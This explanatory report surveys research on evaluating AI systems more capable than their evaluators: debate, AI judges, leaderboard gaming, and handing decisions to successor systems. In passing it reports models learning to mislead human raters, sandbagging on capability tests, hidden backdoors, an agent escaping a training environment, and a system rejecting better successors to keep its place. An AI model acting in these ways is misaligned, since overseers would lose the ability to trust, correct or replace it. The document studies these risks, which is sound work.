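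1. The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. To judge the eight models from one half-year, they used seven or eight from the previous half-year, whose ability they already knew, as reference models.
2. They classed a question as easy if the three best reference models all got it right.
3. An AI judge compared transcripts of the new models' work with transcripts of the reference models' work. It saw only easy questions and only correct solutions, so it had to go by *how* a model had solved them.
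4. The researchers turned these comparisons into an estimate of each new model's ability, and checked it against the model's results on the harder questions.

The baseline, which did not use the transcripts, was a guess that every new model was as good as the average reference model. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the comparisons reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26, or 5.3-fold. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, as the typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat because new models are usually better than old ones. An evaluator who assumed only that might have beaten it too.

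Judges who scored each transcript on its own did not reliably beat the guess. This result gives some support to Erosheva and colleagues' suggestion to compare the best grant applications directly with each other.

The comparisons stayed about as accurate when new models were far ahead of the best reference model, while every other method got worse. This is encouraging because it shows that a judge can place a model beyond the range of its examples. But the gap was between new and old candidates, not between the candidates and the judge, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge can place a much stronger model.

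The method failed on reasoning models, a new kind of model that writes out long chains of working before answering. Companies began releasing many of them in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underrated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error for these five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same half-year. Hiding the long reasoning from the judges seemed to halve the error.

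The method was also less reliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the simple guess in four of ten half-years. It did best in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, it beat the guess for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, even though the judges could not see any model's reasoning.

### One adviser or two opponents

Someone who has to decide whether an answer is right can ask an AI model for help. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, while in debate, two models argue for opposite answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a study of 507 people.

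The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had constrained an existing market or only concerned exploratory research. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate, so neither side had a more capable advocate. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

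| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If it did each equally often, someone who always believed it would be right half the time. People did no better than that, which suggests they could not tell when the adviser was misleading them. The test is harsh, though, because real advisers aren't usually wrong half the time.

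People in the debate group started below 50 per cent, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to the level of guessing. The percentages correspond to 92 people, too few to be confident that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing or better than the 48.8 per cent after consultancy. Stronger evidence comes from a larger pool, which adds people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Before any discussion, 61.3 per cent of that pool's judgments were right. Debate therefore probably helps non-experts, but they still get nearly four in ten questions wrong.

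People's confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Judgments made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right 75 per cent of the time, but only about 28 per cent of judgments were that confident. Weighting votes by confidence improved little on a simple majority vote. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent in the groups that talked.

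Weaker AI judges gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, which could be chance, and the very small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most of the larger models could already answer most of the questions, so they are poor substitutes for a judge who doesn't know the answers. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed models to hold false beliefs about a topic. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13 per cent of the time before a debate and only 8 per cent after it. This result is hard to interpret because a model that keeps giving wrong answers may only be following its instructions.

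Discussion made panels of AI judges more accurate only if the members were different models. It raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one.

### When a critic is worth hearing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. No model had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong, so the comparison between debate and consultancy (the version without a critic) was fairer than in Carro's experiment.

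The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
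| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are clear, although the gain for code fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The other two changes could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped even across a wide capability gap. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, but it still gained 14 points with debate. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. When both conditions were met, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic.

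In a sample of its correct verdicts, the smaller gpt-oss model had checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Sah, Moore and MacCoun saw something similar in people, who were less likely to pay for feedback on an adviser who was confident.

Debate helped mostly by letting judges catch more mistakes. In the three pairings where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many of the right ones as before. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then try it. Rebuttals after the first round of criticism changed almost nothing.

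This explanation is a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge and the judge also stopped checking, so it's unclear which mattered more. Debate may also help less with something like a business strategy, which a judge can't test as easily as a program or the answer to a puzzle.

### Reviewers who follow the answer in front of them

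Companies also use one AI model to review and correct another's answers. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of models, with each model reviewing the other's answers. The reviewed answers were more accurate than the stronger model's unreviewed answers in only 9 of the 96 combinations.

A model can repeat an error in a solution it is reviewing, even when it solves the same problem correctly alone. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were asked how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it correctly worked out that it needed the primes up to 31.62, but then copied Llama's list and answered 10.

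Reviewers often adopted mistakes they would not have made themselves. On questions that the reviewer could answer correctly alone and the other model got wrong, the final answer was right only 40 per cent of the time if the reviewer was the stronger model, and 17 per cent if it was the weaker one. These reviewers gave too little weight to their own answers, whereas the evaluator in the earlier matching model gave too much weight to hers and marked better answers wrong.

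Zhang and Shrestha had both models answer separately and then chose between the answers, which beat review by 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points and cost less. An evaluator who can attempt a question should therefore answer it before seeing the candidate's answer. Telling an AI model to write its own answer first did not make that answer independent when the model had already been shown the candidate's.

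An AI judge that compares its own answer with another model's can favour its own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer to be better 73 per cent of the time, when it was actually better 66 per cent of the time. The stronger judges in the study were more accurate overall but less likely to choose the other answer when their own was wrong. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced the bias, apparently because the judge was less able to recognise its own writing. Rewriting the other answer in the judge's style increased the bias. With no difference in style to go by, the judge seems to have chosen the answer it agreed with.

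People who see an AI model's suggestions also tend to follow them. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with reasons, to questions on which the model was uncertain. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 per cent. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The suggestions mostly helped people to agree with the model, so they are little use to someone trying to catch its mistakes.

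People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9 per cent of all the questions, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of about 78 per cent. The best method tried, based on how confident each side was, reached 69.3 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. The model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right, so it was a poor guide to when people should overrule the model.

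### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and they described each model's general ability with an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If a candidate's rating is *d* points above the evaluator's, and the game favours neither side, then:

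evaluator's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

At a gap of 400 points, that is 9 per cent. A game can be kinder to the evaluator than this, for example if extra ability doesn't help the deceiver much. Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates at the same gap:

| Game | What the evaluator has to do | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
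| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further when the models are stronger. They also hold only if evaluators can work in a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If two steps each succeed 75 per cent of the time, both succeed only 56 per cent of the time.

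Debate did best because better judges were more accurate, while better debaters were no more likely to fool them. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the deceiver more than the evaluator. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The four rates aren't strictly comparable, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, while a player who guesses among five suspects is right much less often. So 51.7 per cent is less reassuring than it looks beside the others. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Pretending to escape in a story is very different from actually escaping.

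Zhang and Shrestha's results also got worse as the gap widened. Weaker reviewers made the stronger model's answers significantly less accurate in 10 of the 13 pairs with a gap of 14 percentage points or more, but in only 12 of the 35 closer pairs. In the worst case, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming problems by 12 points. These reviewers had no critic, whereas Gemini 3 Flash had one and gained from debate across a gap of 50 points.

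### What a public vote rewards

Engels and colleagues took their ratings of general ability from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that began as a university research project in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models using millions of these votes. Like the company at the start of this section, visitors are choosing the better model overall. With so many votes, their random errors mostly cancel out, but their shared tastes don't, so those tastes strongly affect the ranking.

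The clearest case was in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena and it reached second place. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, its answers were full of emojis, and were longer and more engaging than those of the version Meta released to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference.

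Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that companies could also gain by choosing which results to publish. The site let a few of them test many versions privately and reveal only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release. Suppose all 27 were equally good and each score had a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 rating points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 such errors averages about 2.0 standard deviations above zero. By the Elo formula, a model with that score would be expected to beat an equally good model about 53 per cent of the time. The effect is small, but it matters when the leading models have similar scores.

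Companies can also train their models on the votes and requests they receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. In an experiment, training with more Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test of similar requests. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

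LMArena rejected the study's conclusions in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the advantage from picking the best score disappears quickly as new votes come in. This is a good reply about luck, since new votes correct a lucky score, but it doesn't address versions that really do please voters more without being more capable. The Decoder quotes the site's view that if testing helps companies to satisfy millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That is true for a company that wants a pleasant chatbot, but a hospital that wants correct answers needs a different criterion.

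Arena's rules are now stricter. Its policy, last updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the version it tests early is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). Arena also removes a model from the ranking if the public can't use it within two weeks of its score coming out. These rules address what happened with Llama 4. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena publish every score, even those of private versions. In its reply, Arena instead promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions.

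Arena has become more influential since the dispute. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI company uses it and that its paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Some of its customers are therefore companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October. Arena has also started to rank models separately on whether they act without permission, credit statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Visitors who vote for the answer they like better could easily miss all three.

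AI judges are cheaper than human voters but have their own biases. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes research in which two AI judges preferred answers of about 100 words that contained factual errors over correct answers of about 50 words. Many AI judges also favour the answer they see first, while people tend to favour the last. Evaluators can address this by showing each pair in both orders. Where possible, the surest method is to ignore style and check whether the model did what the task required.

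### Answers that convince

Training can make a model's wrong answers harder to detect, even if nobody intends it to. Companies have long trained models to produce answers that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training on two small models of that time, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs. After the training, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more correct.

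The evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. They accepted 41 per cent of the model's wrong answers about the texts before its training and 65 per cent afterwards. The increase was nearly the same for a version trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to pass the few simple tests that evaluators usually tried.

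The evaluators were experienced readers and programming students, and they earned more for correct decisions. But they had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 words and ten minutes for a program, so more time might have helped. The models were also far weaker than today's, and companies have changed their training methods since, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

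Current AI models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people changed strangers' opinions on British policy questions in written conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. In another experiment, a model raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers. Only about a seventh of the AI models' effect on opinions remained after five to ten months.

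The AI models seem to have won by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so a listener who did nothing but check claims would have had about 23 seconds for each.

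These listeners were not trying to catch errors, and the policy questions had no agreed answer, so the experiments don't measure how well an evaluator would do. They do suggest that an evaluator should limit how much a candidate can write. When the researchers limited the AI model to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. An evaluator can also ask for an opponent to argue against the candidate. Like the people in Carro's experiment who had a single adviser, Hackenburg's listeners heard only one side, and they had no one to tell them which of the 37 claims to check.

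## What changes when the candidate is a successor AI system?

A successor system is an AI system that takes over work or decisions from present systems or from people. Much more depends on choosing one than on choosing a customer service chatbot, which a company can replace if it picks the wrong one. People choose successors with growing help from present AI systems, and the system they pick may do research, make decisions and help build the next one. The candidate then becomes an evaluator, so one bad choice can lead to others. Promotion committees have the same problem, but their bad choices take decades to spread through a profession.

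### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, distinguished two kinds of handover to AI systems. People hand over trust when a system could seriously harm them if it tried, so they rely on it not to. They hand over decisions when the system decides by itself, or when a person is nominally in charge but approves whatever it recommends.

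People can trust an AI system, or let it make decisions, to a small degree. A programmer who lets an AI model write her code trusts it a little if it could plant a security flaw that she wouldn't notice. If she also accepts whatever it suggests about how to organise the program, she lets it make some decisions too. At the other extreme, a company might let an AI system design its own successor.

The two kinds of handover need different evidence. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit's board looking for a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and make himself impossible to dismiss. Another would always obey the board, but has a different attitude to risk and would lead the organisation in a direction the board doesn't want. Checking for honesty would rule out only the first candidate.

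The boundary between keeping control and handing it over is blurry. A company's employees could ruin it if they all decided to, yet few people would say that the shareholders have handed over control. It may be more useful to ask how much oversight remains, and whether everything depends on one AI system or on several competing ones.

### What safe deference needs

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, considers a very large handover. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building better successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions. For this to go well, the systems would have to meet several requirements:

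- They must not be scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge while appearing to cooperate.
- They must accept correction and shutdown through the proper channel.
- They must do good work even on tasks that nobody can check well, such as overall strategy.
- They must stay this way for months, while up to hundreds of thousands of copies work at perhaps 50 times human speed.

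The first systems needn't be perfect. Redwood suggests aiming for what a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers would achieve. If the first systems are good enough, they can make the next ones wiser and more trustworthy, and those can do the same for their successors. The essay calls this starting point a "Basin of Good Deference". Its author is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach.

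Employers usually want the most capable applicant. Redwood would instead hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no more capable than top human experts. A wide capability gap is a disadvantage here because less capable systems are less likely to be scheming, are easier to oversee, and would find it harder to seize power if they were the wrong choice.

A more capable system would work faster, but that might save little time. Suppose people need three months to prepare a safe handover, and the AI systems then do work that would take people 20 months. The whole process takes four months if the systems work at 20 times human speed, and just over three months if they work at 500 times human speed. The first systems could also study whether to hand over to more capable ones, much faster than people could.

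The plan is less attractive if the work turns out to require a very capable system. Some of it involves problems with little data, and may require learning as efficiently as the best human experts do. An AI system that learned that efficiently, from far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, might soon surpass people at nearly everything. Redwood guesses that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but isn't confident.

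The essay also says that a hurried handover would pose huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. Its guess is that, after a good start, the systems would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. But it mostly assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming, which is the hardest part of judging a candidate's intentions.

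### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, even if they don't have to. It is a guest post for the research organisation Forethought and presents a personal view. It argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. It also argues that today's societies are probably making moral mistakes as serious as those of the past, and that people would often ignore AI advisers who pointed them out.

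The post sets six conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, stable in their preferences unless they have good reasons to change, and intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They should also have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

Skill at moral philosophy is hard to demonstrate, whereas evaluators can see whether a company does well. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at moral philosophy than the best people. But philosophers disagree about the answers to moral questions, so each may favour the system that shares her views, as the evaluator in the matching model did.

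Whether people should keep a veto over an AI system's decisions depends on how often they would overrule correct ones. The post compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Suppose the system decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time and people catch 40 per cent of its mistakes, which lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points. If they also overrule 1 per cent of its correct decisions, they add back about 1 point and the veto still helps, but if they overrule 5 per cent, they add back nearly 5 points and the veto does harm.

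These figures give all errors equal weight. But a mistaken veto may only delay a good plan, while a catastrophic plan that goes ahead may be impossible to undo. People could reasonably accept many mistaken vetoes to stop one disaster.

Handing decisions over to an AI system may be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and suggests a legal process by which people could take decisions back.

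### Keeping people able to decide

A legal right to take decisions back from AI systems is worth little unless people still have the working governments, courts and companies they would need to use it. This is a reason not to dismantle these institutions after a handover that seems successful. The AI systems might also choose to hand some decisions back.

An institution can continue to exist formally while its members lose the skills it needs. Someone who reviews an AI system's proposals practises judging solutions, but not finding options, choosing under pressure or carrying out a choice. If people hand over the hardest decisions first, they lose the ones that taught them judgment. While the AI systems perform well, nothing exposes the loss. If Kruger and Dunning are right, these people would probably also become worse at noticing the systems' mistakes. An organisation that wants to keep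 good evaluators may have to let them make real decisions, even ones that an AI system would make faster and better.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses how far such people should defer. One view is that if a system reliably beats you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your weaker judgment makes you less accurate. Lange would rather treat the verdict as one reason among others, partly because people who stop reasoning lose their expertise. He thinks they should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

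1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The first situation would be common with a successor system, because many of its most important decisions would be of a kind nobody had been able to test.

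### Thousands of work samples

An employer might ask an applicant for one or two work samples, but a developer can copy an AI candidate and test it on thousands of tasks. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 90 per cent of the scenarios and Mistral Large 3 passed 43 per cent.

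If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a serious fault, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious faults is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 tasks without a serious fault, that upper limit is one in a thousand. If the developer then runs 100,000 copies that each do ten tasks a day, a rate of one in a thousand would produce 1,000 serious faults a day.

The work samples can also be long. In a one-month trial, an AI system working at 50 times human speed could finish a project that would take a person more than four years. But Redwood points out that people might need years to check the result.

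One way round this is to have the system redo research that experts have completed but never published, since those experts already know what good work on the problem looks like. Developers can also deliberately supervise some training less well and measure how much worse the system behaves. If it behaves hardly any worse, they have some reason to expect good behaviour on tasks they can't supervise at all.

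### Inspecting a candidate that training has shaped

Employers can't read an applicant's thoughts, but developers can partly inspect an AI candidate, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They might notice if the candidate was working out which tests people might run. But its training may have rewarded it for looking good. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training for human approval made wrong answers harder to detect. In an essay, Redwood warns that a system can pick up habits that do well in training and in similar tests but not in practice. Redwood adds that recent models sometimes game their tasks in real use too, and blames flawed feedback in training.

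Human applicants also learn to look good, but nobody has spent months adjusting their brains according to how good they looked.

An AI candidate may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. An artificial situation can bring out unusual behaviour even if the candidate isn't scheming. Job applicants know when they are in an interview too, but most would struggle to keep up a false impression through a year of work.

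Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate would misbehave in real use, and that a set of tests catches 95 per cent of such candidates when they act naturally. If good candidates always pass, a pass lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If half of the bad candidates recognise the tests and behave well throughout, a pass lowers it only to about 5.5 per cent. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a system that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

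A model that deliberately did badly on a test of a dangerous ability would look safer than it is, and developers have begun to treat this problem as part of testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's newest models, covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

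### Shared faults and short records

Suppose 5 per cent of candidates have a blind spot that tests don't reveal. A company that hires 1,000 people will get about 50 with the blind spot, and the other 950 may catch the mistakes it causes. A company that runs 1,000 copies of one AI system will probably avoid the blind spot, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every copy has it and none catches the mistakes.

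Copies that are reliable at first could also go wrong together during long projects, for example by convincing one another of something false. Redwood suggests having the copies monitor one another, which helps only if they don't all go wrong in the same way.

A senior human candidate may have decades of results, while a new AI system has none at its new level. Its predecessors' records are only partly relevant, because a change in training can alter ability and behaviour. The AI judges that underrated the first reasoning models had learned from an older kind of model.

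Developers can build a track record for the candidate by handing over work gradually, starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. But it is too risky to let a candidate practise the most dangerous decisions, such as whether to build a much more capable system.

### Is a more capable system more trustworthy?

Capability and trustworthiness are easy to confuse in test scores. Petrova and Burden cite research showing that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer can appear to make a model safer just by making it more capable. They also cite a benchmark on which honesty did not correlate with capability.

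In one study, newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. Gemini 3.0 Pro, for example, averaged 4.00 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Mistral Large 3 scored slightly lower than Mistral Small 3.2, so an evaluator can't safely infer good behaviour from ability.

Petrova and Burden also found that models which did well on one kind of good behaviour tended to do well on most others. The exception was self-preservation, since models that scored higher on it tended to score lower on the rest. If a general factor underlies these scores, evaluators can infer something about untested behaviour from the behaviour they have tested. However, a single AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did all the scoring. A judge that favoured some models' style would produce the same pattern by giving those models higher marks for everything.

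### Do AI evaluators favour models like themselves?

Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, gave another Claude model the highest score, 4.66, and itself the second highest, 4.65. Petrova and Burden checked whether their judge favored models from its own family and found the bias negligible. They cite a 2023 study which found that AI judges inflated scores for such models.

They also had people score 50 of the conversations. The judge's scores correlated 0.84 with the average human scores, and 84 per cent were within one point. But the judge and the people often gave different reasons for their scores. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.69 on which good behaviours they had seen and only 0.11 on which bad ones. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the judge would detect the faults people care about in a new candidate.

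By contrast, AI judges in Mahbub and Feng's experiments favoured their own answers. Those judges chose between their own answer and another model's, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored one conversation at a time against written criteria. Written criteria may reduce self-preference, much as anchored rating scales help interviewers, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A system that helps choose its successor could also have a motive to choose badly. It might reject a better candidate to keep its place, like the professors in Carmichael's model, or approve a candidate because it shares the system's hidden goals. The scoring studies didn't test for either motive, because the judge had nothing to gain or lose.

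As a precaution, Bentham's Bulldog proposes handing over power only if the leading models from several companies agree on the plan. If three models each approved 10 per cent of bad plans, and their errors were independent, all three would approve the same bad plan only one time in a thousand. If they had all learned the same mistake, they would still approve it one time in ten.

### Ten choices in a row

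If each system helps choose the next, evaluators have to choose well many times. Suppose each choice is sound with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that ten in a row are all sound is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Raising that chance to 0.95 would require each choice to be sound with probability about 0.995.

Different assumptions change the result considerably:

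| Assumption | Chance that all ten choices are sound |
|---|---|
| Each choice has a 5% risk of being unsound | 60% |
| The risk starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point each time | 37% |
| The risk starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% |
| The risk is always 5%, but a later check finds and reverses four in five unsound choices | 90% |
| The risk is 5% in total, because one shared flaw spoils either all ten choices or none | 95% |

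The risk might rise if the capability gap grew faster than evaluators' methods improved. Redwood hopes for something more like the third row, where each generation makes the next more trustworthy. In that case, most of the risk would come from the first few choices, so extra time would be most valuable there.

Later checks help only if people act on the results before the unsound system makes irreversible changes. The checker must also be able to detect the flaw. A system that passed its own flaw on to its successor might well approve that successor again.

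In the last row, correlated errors make a perfect run more likely, but they also mean that if one choice is wrong, all of them are. Correlated errors also make adding evaluators less useful. If three evaluators are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right about 99.3 per cent of the time, and the chance of ten sound choices rises from 60 to 93 per cent. With three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 60 per cent.

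### How laboratories decide on release

The rules AI laboratories publish for releasing models are mostly about whether a model is too dangerous, rather than whether it should take over from people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that some developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance and connect test results to decisions about development or release. In one type of test, novices simulate part of an attack with and without a model, and researchers measure how much the model helps.

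Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon assesses the model against capability levels set in advance and describes independent testing. A company can also release a model in stages, as Google did by giving Argon first to cybersecurity defenders (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*).

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that tests are becoming less useful for deciding whether to release a model. Companies justify releases partly by arguing that the risk is below some level, and they can support that argument by showing that the model fails tests of dangerous abilities. Once models pass the hardest tests available, the tests can no longer show what the models can't do. A possible remedy is to test models on unsolved problems.

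Release also comes late in the process of choosing a successor. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Before deciding whether to release such a model, a company could use it to help build the next one, so rules for choosing successors would have to apply from the start of internal use.

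### The dispute over capability limits

Limits on capability would keep the gap between people and AI systems from growing faster than people can manage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed a way to measure progress towards such limits. His measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 does as well as one that always gives the correct next word (or part of a word) a one in four chance. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

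A week later, on November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for shared limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent got out of a training environment. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

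Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, models learn from rewards for good answers, a stage called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
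- **Developers could game it.** They could change the training in a way that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
- **It could encourage riskier training.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

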